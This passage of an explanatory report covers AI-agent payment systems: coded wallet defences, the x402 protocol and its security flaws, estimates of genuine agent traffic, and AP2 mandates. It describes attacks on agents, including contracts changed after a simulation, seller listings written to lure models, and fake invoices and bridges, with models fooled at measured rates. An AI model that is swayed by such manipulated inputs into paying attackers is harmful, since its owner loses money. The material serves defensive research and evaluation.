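Ghosh tested coded defences on harder problems, including trades and contracts that change after the wallet has checked them. The test used a simulated blockchain, a wallet holding about $1.85 million and 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful.

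| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of allowed contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulated transaction checked against a spending policy | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| The same check, plus conditions enforced during payment | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

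The simulation did worst of the three defences because it shows what a transaction would do at the time of the check, and an attacker can change the conditions before the transaction runs. For example, the creator of a token can set its transfer fee to zero during the check and then raise it to 90%, so that the payee receives a tenth of the payment. The full system also sets a minimum that the payee must receive, and the wallet's contract cancels the transaction if less arrives. The attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 scenarios with such changes.

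Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review transactions in 120 of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for the full system. It spotted some risky trades before anything had gone wrong, which the simulation could not do. But in one set of five attacks, it approved two without the simulation results and all five with them, because the attacker changed the contract only after the simulation had run.

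All nine attacks that got past the full system were slow drains. Each consisted of 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8%, within the 3% the policy allowed. A $5,000 budget per session held the losses to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without any defence. As with the ten $5 purchases, only the limit on the total helped.

The budget also blocked some harmless transactions, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the system allowed 183 of the 200, and the budget accounted for nine of the 17 refusals. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well the defence would work in practice, though the reasons for the failures are more likely to apply there.

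In a smaller trial, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model operated the wallet themselves. Both ignored a fake invoice but proposed a deposit into a fake version of a bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains. The coded system refused the deposit. It would also have refused a genuine bridge, because the deposit takes money out of the wallet and nothing comes back in the same transaction. The owner would have to approve genuine bridges in advance, and the protection would then depend on how well the owner chose them.

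*LivePI* (2026) tested agents with access to cryptocurrency wallets, email and other sensitive resources, and found that adding seven coded rules to a standard set cut the attack success rate to 0%. The rules rarely interfered with ordinary work, but they did not cover many of the tools in that part of the test, so the result is little evidence of whether stricter rules would interfere more.

### What a supplier can count on

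Suppose a supplier does a $5 job for the agent with the $50 daily cap and sends an invoice. If the agent has already spent its $50, the account rejects the agent's payment even though it holds thousands of dollars. An attacker who tricks the agent into using up its allowance each morning therefore harms its honest suppliers as well as its owner.

The owner can also withdraw the money first, like the firm with the $100 cap in the earlier example. Cloudflare's design expressly allows this. Raising the cap would not help, because a spending limit does not ensure that a payment is made. A supplier who wants certainty needs escrow or payment in advance.

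## x402, paying for each web request

x402 is a protocol that attaches a price and a payment to an ordinary web request, so that an agent can buy a single piece of data without opening an account with the seller. It gives suppliers a way to charge agents they have never dealt with in advance, often in amounts smaller than the fee on a card payment. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered codes that web servers send in reply to requests, like the familiar 404, "Not Found". The web's standards reserved the code for payments decades ago but never defined how it should work.

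### Buying one cent's worth of data

The x402 specification uses the example of a client buying market data for one cent. When the client is an agent, the three programs involved are the agent, the seller's server and a facilitator, which checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain.

1. The agent requests the data. Neither side has promised anything yet.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: 10,000 units of USDC (a unit is a millionth of a dollar), the network to pay on, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds. The seller doesn't sign these terms in the basic protocol, so they are a quote and not a commitment.
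3. The agent signs a transfer authorization and sends it with a second request. The authorization has six fields: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the time it becomes valid, the time it expires and a random one-time number. In the example it is valid for 65 seconds.
4. The server passes the authorization to the facilitator. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time, compares the details with the seller's terms, and simulates the transfer. No money has moved, and the check does not reserve any.
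5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the USDC contract, which moves the cent and records the one-time number as used. This is settlement, and the payer cannot reverse it.
6. The server sends the data, along with the identifier of the blockchain transaction.

Neither the seller nor the facilitator can raise the amount or redirect the money, because changing any field invalidates the buyer's signature. They also cannot collect the payment twice, because the USDC contract rejects a number that has already been used. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's documentation.

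The signature is weaker as a promise to the seller, because the owner can empty the wallet before settlement and make the authorization worthless. However, the seller depends on the buyer's balance for only a few seconds.

The exchange does not bind the seller to deliver. The code requires only a valid signature and does not check whether the data arrived or was any good, so a seller can take the cent and return an error message. An optional extension, listed in the x402 Foundation's documentation, lets sellers sign their offers and receipts. This gives a cheated buyer evidence for a dispute but does not return the money. Other developers have built refunds and escrow on top of x402, but these systems need a way to decide whether the seller delivered.

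This may not matter much for small, repeated purchases. The agent risks one cent and can stop buying after the first bad answer, so a seller that hopes to sell it thousands more has a reason to give good answers. A seller of a single $500 report doesn't have that incentive, and if buyers complain, it can start again under a new address.

Some servers deliver before the payment settles, because waiting for a blockchain slows the reply. The seller then takes the risk that the payment will fail. In its basic form, x402 always requires one side to trust the other, and the seller chooses which.

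### Three ways to charge

The purchase above uses the "exact" scheme, in which the buyer authorizes a fixed price. The x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* describes two alternatives, one for prices that depend on usage and one for many small payments.

Under the "upto" scheme, the buyer authorizes a maximum for one request and the seller charges for actual usage. In an example from Base's documentation, the buyer authorizes $0.10 and pays $0.04. Code enforces the maximum, but the seller measures the usage, so a dishonest seller could charge the full $0.10 for $0.04 worth of work. The seller also has to decide in advance what to charge for a request that fails or stops halfway. And since the scheme doesn't lock any money, the buyer may no longer have $0.10 when the seller tries to collect.

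Thirdweb, which makes tools for blockchain developers, has a version of x402 in which one signature covers many payments. Verges's *Sign once, settle many times with x402* gives the example of a user who authorizes $1 once and then spends a cent a hundred times. This is convenient for a long chat with an AI service, but the seller has to track how much of the dollar is left.

The third scheme, "batch-settlement", does lock money. As x402 Foundation's *Batch Settlement* explains, the buyer first deposits funds in an escrow contract. With each request, the agent signs a voucher for the total it owes so far. The seller checks the voucher, replies immediately and collects later, claiming vouchers from many buyers in one transaction.

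Suppose the agent expects to make several one-cent queries. The standard software deposits five times the price, or five cents. After three queries the seller holds vouchers for one, two and three cents, and needs only the last to claim three cents. The remaining two cents can go back to the buyer.

This deposit is a binding commitment by the buyer. To get the money back without the seller's cooperation, the buyer has to go through a waiting period, one day in the sample code, during which the seller can claim what it is owed. A seller that misses the deadline, or loses its copy of the vouchers when a server restarts, may go unpaid.

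The seller makes no matching commitment to deliver the data. The contract pays the seller for any voucher the agent has signed, and the agent signs before it sees the data, so the seller can collect a cent for a query it never answered. But the agent can then refuse to sign another voucher, and the seller cannot withdraw the rest of the deposit without one. The agent therefore loses at most the price of one query, however large the deposit.

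### What the security analyses found

Two 2026 papers analyzed the security of x402. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues) tested Coinbase's four official software kits, its facilitator and an AI service running on Thirdweb's system. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang) examined Coinbase's TypeScript kit, two kits from other developers and four live services on a test network, where the money has no value. Most of the failures the papers reported cost the seller money.

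| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss | What the researchers tested | Repair reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds and pays a bad seller | Buyer | Three models choosing from an imitation catalog | None |
| The server accepts a payment for the wrong item, or accepts it twice | Seller | Six different kits, Coinbase's facilitator, live test services | Partial, for Solana only |
| The server delivers but cannot collect | Seller | Thirdweb's system and three kits | None |
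| The facilitator reports wrongly, or an outsider gets ahead of it | Seller or buyer | A simulated facilitator, a live test service, a settlement contract | None |

#### Finding a seller

Agents can look for sellers in a catalog called the Bazaar, where sellers describe their own services. Li and colleagues built an imitation of it from entries in a public catalog and gave three models 180 queries each. The models chose one invented seller, whose description was written to appeal to models, 69% to 72% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random from a full shortlist of ten. In a separate test, five fake sellers with realistic descriptions together received 60% of the choices, but only 13% to 20% in the crowded cryptocurrency category.

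The three models tested (GPT-5.3, Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7) are no longer the best available, and the catalog only approximated the real one. But all three were fooled about equally often, which suggests that a better model may not be enough as long as anyone can write their own catalog entry. Restricting payments to a list of approved recipients would prevent the loss, but it would stop the agent from using any seller its owner doesn't already know about.

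#### Matching payments to purchases

The buyer signs six fields, none of which identifies the purchase. A payment for one item can therefore be used for another at the same price from the same seller, unless the seller's software checks which item the payment was for. None of the six kits checked this properly, and in a trial by Ling and colleagues the substitution worked all 100 times. They also found that 331 of the 868 sites they surveyed in Coinbase's catalog offered several items at the same price.

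The seller still receives its price, so the harm is mostly that its rules about who may buy what can be broken. An item might be out of stock or open only to certain customers. Ling and colleagues propose adding a digital fingerprint of the whole request to the signed message. This would require changing the protocol, since no kit can add a signed field on its own.

Sellers lose more when a server does not keep track of which payments it has already honoured. The USDC contract collects each payment only once, but it does not limit how many times the server answers. Using Coinbase's facilitator, Ling and colleagues got two answers for one payment in 3 of 50 rounds. On one live test service, Li and colleagues got 248 answers for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. The partial fix for Solana, another blockchain, keeps a record of recent payments for two minutes. x402 also has an optional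 payment identifier that helps a server recognise a repeated request.

Ordinary web caches can cause a similar loss. A cache stores copies of web pages to speed up delivery, and it may give a stored answer to somebody who hasn't paid. None of the three kits that Li and colleagues examined included an instruction for caches not to store paid answers. With one common type of cache, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the paid content. After the researchers added this standard instruction, none did.

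#### Delivering before collecting

AI services are especially exposed to nonpayment because the seller does not know the cost of an answer until the model finishes writing it, and users like to see the text as it appears. In one test on Thirdweb's system, the service answered 50 requests but could collect payment for only four, because the buyer's authorization did not cover the rest. It delivered answers worth 4.7 cents and received about a tenth of a cent. In another test, the facilitator's limit on settlements per second left 45 of 50 answers unpaid.

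Ling and colleagues attribute the first result to the "upto" scheme. That seems only partly right, because they tested Thirdweb's version, which lets a buyer reuse a signature, whereas the official version allows only one request per signature. But the official version still leaves the money in the buyer's wallet until settlement, so a buyer could authorize more than the wallet holds.

The paper suggests several defences. The seller can hold back the answer until the payment settles, which protects the seller but makes the buyer pay before seeing anything. The seller can also have the buyer lock the maximum charge in escrow first, which takes longer and adds fees, or can collect payment at intervals while the model writes. In the paper's test, collecting every 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) limited the loss from a broken-off request to a tenth of a cent.

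Pricing an AI answer raises another problem, which changing the order of steps can't solve. Many models reason at length before they answer. The seller pays for that reasoning, but the buyer sees only the answer. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anywhere from 1 to 9 cents, and the seller sets a price of *P* cents based on the visible answer alone. The price is then *P* times the cost of the cheapest request, while the cost of the most expensive request is 9/*P* times the price. The product of these two ratios is always 9, so lowering one raises the other. The best compromise is 3 cents, at which the buyer of the cheapest answer pays triple its cost and the seller of the most expensive one recovers a third.

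In general, if costs range from *C*ₘᵢₙ to *C*ₘₐₓ, the larger of the two ratios is at least √(*C*ₘₐₓ/*C*ₘᵢₙ). A seller can avoid the dilemma by also charging for the hidden reasoning, up to the maximum the buyer authorized, but then the buyer has to trust the seller's count.

#### Relying on the facilitator

A facilitator cannot steal the payment, but it can mislead the seller about whether the payment went through. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a dishonest facilitator could get the seller to deliver without payment every time. Even an honest one can confirm a payment too early, because blockchains occasionally discard their latest entries. In the worst simulated case, this left 5.2% of deliveries unpaid. But the simulation assumed a 5% chance that the blockchain would drop a payment, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens on a real network. Waiting for 12 further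 blocks almost eliminated the problem but took about 25 seconds, which is a long wait for a one-cent answer but reasonable for an expensive one.

The buyer can also lose money, because anyone who sees a signed authorization can submit it to the USDC contract before the facilitator does. The cent still goes to the seller, but the facilitator's attempt then fails and the server does not send the data. Li and colleagues produced this outcome on a live test service, where the buyer paid and got another 402 reply. An outsider gains nothing directly by doing this, so it is more useful for sabotage than for theft. The official contract for "upto" prevents it by accepting a payment only if the facilitator named by the buyer submits it.

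Faults in one facilitator could affect many sellers at once. Ling and colleagues found that a single operator handled settlement for 195 of the 263 active sellers on Base.

#### How much damage there has been

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported theirs to Coinbase. Neither paper documents large losses, which is weak evidence of safety. When a server answers twice for one payment, the blockchain shows one normal payment, and only the seller's own records could reveal the second answer. Ling and colleagues do cite two developers who reported similar faults in real use.

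### From Coinbase to the Linux Foundation

Coinbase released x402 on 6 May 2025, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare then joined Coinbase as an original partner in a planned x402 Foundation. Version 2 followed in December 2025, after two weeks of public comment on a draft.

On 2 April 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it was launching the x402 Foundation as a neutral home for the protocol. The x402 Foundation began operating on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe and Circle. The Linux Foundation announced the same day that Coinbase had finished handing over the protocol. The members' organisation manages funding and business matters, while the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes the technical work as open to all contributors.

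The change reduces Coinbase's control over the protocol but does not affect who can undo a payment. The x402 Foundation maintains the message rules and has no power over money that has already moved. Circle can still freeze USDC at a seller's address. The foundation also cannot make sellers or facilitators install a fix, because each chooses which software to run.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

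Stripe, an online payments company, supports x402 but also has a rival standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, with Tempo, which runs a blockchain for payments. The protocol launched on 18 March 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Linux Foundation Launches x402 Foundation With 22 Industry Backers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) describes x402 as one of at least two standards competing for payments between machines.

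The Machine Payments Protocol also uses code 402 to ask for payment. *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a proposed internet standard from the IETF, appears to describe the protocol's base layer. The draft defines a general way for a server to demand payment and leaves the details of each payment method to separate documents.

The main difference from an "exact" purchase is the session, in which an agent authorizes a sum in advance and spends it in small amounts. On Tempo, according to the documentation of viem, a software library for blockchain developers, the payer funds a channel and signs vouchers for a growing total, the payee uses them to collect payment, and any refund goes to the payer. x402's "batch-settlement" works in much the same way, so the two standards now differ less than their basic versions do.

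An agent that deposits $5 in such a channel gives the seller good reason to answer the next few hundred one-cent queries without waiting for a blockchain transaction each time. The seller can collect only the amount the agent has signed for, but it can collect that amount even if its answers were useless.

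## How much x402 traffic comes from agents

By October 2026, x402 had carried well over 100 million payments. Most were probably not purchases by AI agents, though companies and news reports often describe them that way. One large study found that 85% of the payments it examined on Base, the network with the most x402 payments, went between linked accounts. An analysis that looked specifically for agents attributed less than 4% of the money to them.

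### What a payment record leaves out

The blockchain records who paid whom, how much and when in an x402 purchase on Base, but not the web request that led to the payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the payment looks like any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorization, so a count of such transfers is only an upper limit on the use of x402.

The record also doesn't show how the payer decided to buy. An agent might pay a cent for a share price it needs for a report, a script might buy the same price every minute, and the seller might buy it from itself with a second wallet. All three would leave the same kind of entry. Dune's data table *Agentic payments* selects payments by protocol, so it would include all three.

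The usual signs of fake trading are little help here. Investigators look for wallets that are active around the clock, pay identical amounts or get their money from one source. But a genuine agent may also run all night and pay the same one-cent price each time, and a company that provides agent wallets may fund them all from one account.

A wallet operator can inflate the count at very little cost, because the facilitator normally pays the blockchain's transaction fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that repeating all 136.7 million payments in their study would cost facilitators about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. A larger sample of fee receipts gave a lower estimate of $142,996.

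A seller can inflate its payment count by repeatedly paying itself with the same money. Suppose it gives 100 wallets $10 each and has each buy 1,000 answers for a cent each. On the blockchain, this looks like 100 customers making 100,000 purchases for $1,000 in revenue, but the seller has its $1,000 back and can start again. This can be worth the effort because public rankings such as x402scan order services by completed payments, and promoters of some tokens cite payment activity.

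The subsidy shrank on 1 January 2026, when Coinbase's facilitator, which handled 64% of the payments, began charging for each one. The daily number of payments on Base fell by about 684,000. Some large operators also wound down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

### Where the money went on Base

Ling and colleagues studied x402 payments over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a USDC transfer as an x402 payment if it used a signed authorization and one of 30 known facilitators submitted it. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. Including transfers submitted by anyone else would have added less than 3% to the number of payments but raised their value to $772 million, so any dollar total depends heavily on which facilitators it covers.

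To find out whether buyers and sellers were independent, the researchers traced where buyers' wallets got their money and where sellers sent the money they received. They grouped wallets into a cluster if the wallets shared an unusual source of funds or had deliberately similar addresses. Exchanges did not count as a shared source, because they fund many unrelated customers. The researchers then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's cluster.

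| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer is in no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

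Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster centres on an address advertised by lnpay, a payment service. One funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the lnpay address. The address sent 98.3% of its receipts back to the funder and the remaining $6,917 elsewhere.

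Internal payments could still reflect real purchases, because a company could hold its customers' agent wallets in one cluster and use the blockchain as its own ledger. Ling and colleagues make no claim about whether such operators have real customers. They argue only that these entries are not evidence of independent adoption, just as nobody would count the entries in Stripe's internal accounts as sales. Some wallets are linked only by shared funding, and treating all the payments that depend on those links as independent would reduce the combined fictitious and internal share from 85.0% to 72.4%.

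The study puts the value of independent activity between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all payments that the researchers could not prove fictitious, and leaving out internal payments reduces it to $12.8 million. The lower figure covers only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's catalog. It omits honest sellers who aren't listed there, but the true value could still be lower, because listed sellers may have links to their buyers that the researchers missed.

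The researchers tried to narrow the range by training classifiers on 438 payers that a panel had labelled as organic or not. The classifiers labelled 88% of the unattributed payers as manufactured. This is weak evidence, since the panel saw only summaries of payment behaviour and could not find out who was behind a wallet.

Neither bound measures agent traffic, because a person's script that buys from an unrelated seller counts as independent, while an agent whose wallet sits in a company's cluster does not. Customers of listed services tended to pay at particular times of day, whereas payers in the other two groups mostly paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. Human routines therefore seem to shape demand for listed services, which would fit both agents working for people and scripts that people start themselves.

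### An attempt to isolate the agents

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents from other software. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, made through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, remained.

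Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The permissive test counts as an agent any payer whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Under these tests, agents account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $154,000 to $1.92 million. That is 0.3% to 3.6% of the original $52.7 million.

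Requiring amounts to vary could exclude many real agents. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services while a script repeats one purchase, but acknowledges that many agents may have a single purpose. An agent that monitors competitors' prices for a shop by buying the same one-cent search 500 times a day would fail both tests, as would an agent that makes only $5 purchases.

The tests can also overcount agent traffic. A script that buys a service priced by usage pays varying amounts, so it could pass the permissive test. The initial screens may also miss circular payments when enough wallets take part. For example, 337 wallets paid the lnpay address, far more than the ten buyers Hodge requires.

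The strict estimate of $154,000 is close to Ling and colleagues' lower bound of $187,861, but this only weakly confirms either figure, because one depends on how the payer behaves and the other on whether the seller is listed and appears independent.

### Why the published totals differ

Other totals come from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, as reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), and from Visa, which worked with the data company Artemis. Levine compares three more totals, all for the same 30 days, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*.

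| Whose figure | Period | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | To the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million payments | x402 payments on Base |
| Visa and Artemis | To 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million payments, $15.0 million | x402 payments, without identified wash trades and tests |
| x402.org | 30 days | $24 million | The protocol website's own total |
| Allium | The same 30 days | About $3 million | x402 payments found on the blockchain |
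| Artemis | The same 30 days | $1.6 million | x402 payments, without wallets that pay themselves or move money in circles |

Chainalysis and Ling and colleagues differ mainly in how they interpret similar numbers. Chainalysis treats x402 payments as agent commerce because the protocol was built for it. Its somewhat narrower count had only just passed 100 million in June 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, when Ling and colleagues' count stood at 136.7 million. Excluding the 27.5 million payments that wallets made to themselves would explain most of this gap.

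Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for ongoing work. But an operator who recycles money also funds wallets repeatedly and spends quickly. In one cluster that Ling and colleagues found, the operator got the money back 16 seconds after sending it to a payer.

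The x402.org figure is the hardest to explain. Particle News' *Coinbase’s x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base* reports that in June 2026 the website showed 72.4 million payments worth $24.24 million over 30 days. Ling and colleagues counted only 25.3 million on Base from January to late June, and 49.5 million on Solana in their entire study. The website's figure may have been out of date, since it is much closer to the total for November 2025, when Base alone had 64.3 million payments. It may also have included transfers that the other counts leave out.

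Visa's filtered total is modest in dollars but includes 109.6 million payments, while the academic study found 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base. Payments on Solana and Polygon account for some of the difference. Visa's filter probably also keeps many payments between wallets with a common funder, which the study counts as internal.

Dollar totals can count the same money several times. Shen and colleagues examined one x402 contract on Base that had handled $130,171 by September 2026. About 80% of this passed through on one day, when someone sent $9,997 through a chain of addresses that split it in half at each step. At least 42% of that day's volume was money already counted.

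Figures for Base alone are also becoming less representative. Solana overtook Base in daily x402 payments in August 2026, according to Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions*. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) describes a month of activity on a network that TRM Labs and the academic study did not cover.

### What the buyers are paying for

The largest category in Chainalysis's data is answers from AI models, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Levine's examples include Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query to extract text from websites, Browserbase, which sells browser sessions, and Freepik, which generates images. All three accept cards, but x402 lets buyers try them once without a subscription. Sales teams' agents also pay pennies to look up potential customers.

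These purchases account for little of the money. More than 87% of the payments in Chainalysis's October report were for less than 10 cents, but TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above a dollar made up 95% of the value. The uses of the money have also changed quickly. Hodge found that speculation dominated in late 2025, much of it apparently the creation of new tokens. A single payment contract then accounted for most of the volume in early 2026, before AI services recovered in the middle of the year.

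Few advertised services have earned much. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalog, but these shared only 811 payment addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. Buyers have hardly used "upto", the scheme for usage-based prices. The 11 addresses that advertised it had earned at most $1,041 in total, including any fixed-price sales.

### What small purchases show about commitment

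These payments would be little evidence of whether agents keep promises, even if agents had made all of them. The buyer of a one-cent answer pays immediately and can't take the money back, so it has no later obligation to break. The payments show that software can spend money without a person approving each purchase, and that some owners will risk small sums this way.

Repeat purchases are more informative, because a buyer that keeps returning to an independent seller is presumably getting what it pays for. Payers of listed services had a median active span of 16 days, which suggests some repeat business. But 73% of all payers on Base were active on only one day. Payers in the fictitious group had the longest median span, 220 days, so a long series of payments is evidence of trust only if the buyer and seller are independent.

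Deposits would be better evidence, but payment counts are a poor measure of deposits. When an agent signs vouchers against a deposit, the blockchain records the deposit and the seller's claim but not each purchase, so a hundred purchases may appear as one payment.

The larger gap is that nobody can tell from the blockchain how often sellers cheat, because a completed payment looks the same whether the seller sent good data, bad data or nothing. An escrow contract that held the money until someone accepted the work would at least record whether the seller was paid or the buyer got a refund.

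## AP2, signed proof of what the owner authorized

A blockchain payment shows which key signed it, but not what the wallet's owner asked for. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an agent presents mandates, which are signed records of what its owner has authorized it to buy. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates before the purchase goes through, and the parties can produce them later in a dispute. A mandate does not set money aside, so it gives the merchant less assurance of payment than escrow does.

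### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

Google released AP2 on 16 September 2025 with support for stablecoins and partners including Coinbase and Salesforce (Weiss, 2025, *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*). More than 60 firms backed the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had three mandates, covering the owner's request, the final basket and the payment.

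In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google also announced version 0.2, which lets agents buy things while their owners are away. Mastercard gave the alliance a second standard, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to keep a tamper-proof log of the actions an owner has authorized.

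The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for EMV payment cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments. It would let the companies that handle a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### What each mandate contains

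Version 0.2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what method. Each comes in an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which approves one particular purchase.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Owner | Merchant |
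| Closed checkout | The exact order | Owner if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, date and payment method | Owner | Credential provider and card network |
| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | Owner if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider is the service, such as a digital wallet for cards, that holds the owner's payment details. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of the merchant's or provider's work.

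The owner approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise a manipulated agent could show the owner one order and obtain a signature for another. The company that supplies the agent can sign on the owner's behalf once the owner has consented on a trusted surface. Merchants then have to trust that company, which must keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

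The merchant also signs the order, and both closed mandates contain a digital fingerprint of that signed order. A payment approved for one order therefore fails the check if someone attaches it to another. The basic x402 payment lacks this link, so researchers were able to pay for one item and receive a different one at the same price.

### Two tickets, with the owner present

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy "two tickets under $200 before Friday" for a particular concert. If the owner stays to approve the order, the purchase works as follows:

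1. The agent finds two seats at $96 each, and the merchant returns a signed order for $192.
2. The agent chooses one of the owner's cards from the credential provider and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the owner the order and the price. The owner approves, for example with a face scan, and this signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this order.
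5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it signed, then sends the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the money.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The owner can check that there are two tickets, they cost less than $200 and the seats are acceptable, so the code doesn't have to interpret the instruction. According to the specification, an ordinary web checkout could often replace this procedure. AP2 matters more when nobody is present to check the order.

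### The same purchase with the owner absent

If the tickets are not yet on sale, the owner can sign two open mandates and leave. Both name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. When the tickets go on sale, the agent assembles an order, signs the closed mandates with its key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider then check the order against the owner's limits.

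Before the owner leaves, the owner's instruction has to become limits that a program can check. The agent drafts these limits, and it can misread the instruction.

| Words in the instruction | What code can check | What depends on the model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | The order contains exactly two matching items and nothing else | Whether the owner would accept one if only one is left |
| "tickets" | Each item's product number is on the approved list | Which products belong on the list |
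| "under $200" | The payment is at most 19,999 cents | Whether the limit applies to each ticket or to both |
| "before Friday" | The payment date falls before a fixed moment | Whether Friday is the deadline for buying or for the concert, and in which time zone |

The agent has to repeat its understanding to the owner, who can correct it before signing. Once the owner signs, the limit binds the purchase even if it is wrong. The units can also cause errors. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. Software that read cents as dollars would turn a limit of $199.99 into $19,999.

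Some of an owner's wishes match no existing type of constraint. In one of the documentation's examples, an owner wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can enforce the price, but enforcing closeness to the stage would require a list of acceptable seats or a new type of constraint. Developers can define new types, but a merchant whose software does not recognise a constraint's type must treat that constraint as failed. The merchant can also ask the owner to approve the order in person, which may be necessary if the tickets had no product numbers when the owner signed.

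The parties that perform these checks also have different incentives. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee, and it has no obvious reason to let a bad payment through. The merchant checks the items, but it has a reason to be lax because it wants the sale. AP2 hides the contents of the order from the payment companies for privacy, so a merchant that ignored the product list could be paid for the wrong tickets. The owner would have to discover this afterwards and use the mandates to prove it.

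Another risk is that an agent reuses an open mandate. After the agent signs one order, its software must stop it from signing another under the same mandate unless a receipt shows that the merchant or provider rejected the first. Credential providers may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to. If neither check stops it, an agent with permission to spend $199.99 once could do so twice. Owners who want repeat purchases can set a frequency and a total budget, but someone has to keep a running total, as with the daily caps on agent wallets.

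### Proof of authority and money in escrow

A mandate proves that the owner gave the agent permission, but not that the owner can pay. Suppose an agent with a valid $500 mandate orders a translation, and the owner's card reaches its credit limit before the merchant charges it. The merchant has strong evidence of what the owner authorized but doesn't get the money. If the $500 were in escrow, the merchant would know that the money was there and that the owner could not spend it elsewhere. The merchant would still have to meet the condition for release.

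If the translation turns out to be useless, the signed order shows what the merchant agreed to supply, which may help the buyer win a refund. AP2's receipts record whether the merchant accepted the order and whether the payment succeeded, but not the quality of the work. AP2 also has no mechanism for withholding payment until the buyer accepts the work.

AP2 also leaves the rules for disputes and liability to others, though its documentation suggests that a card network could compare a customer's complaint with the signed checkout mandate. The evidence is clearest when somebody has broken a limit. If an agent buys poor seats that satisfy every limit, the records show that the owner authorized the purchase but not why the agent chose those seats.

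### Paying in stablecoins

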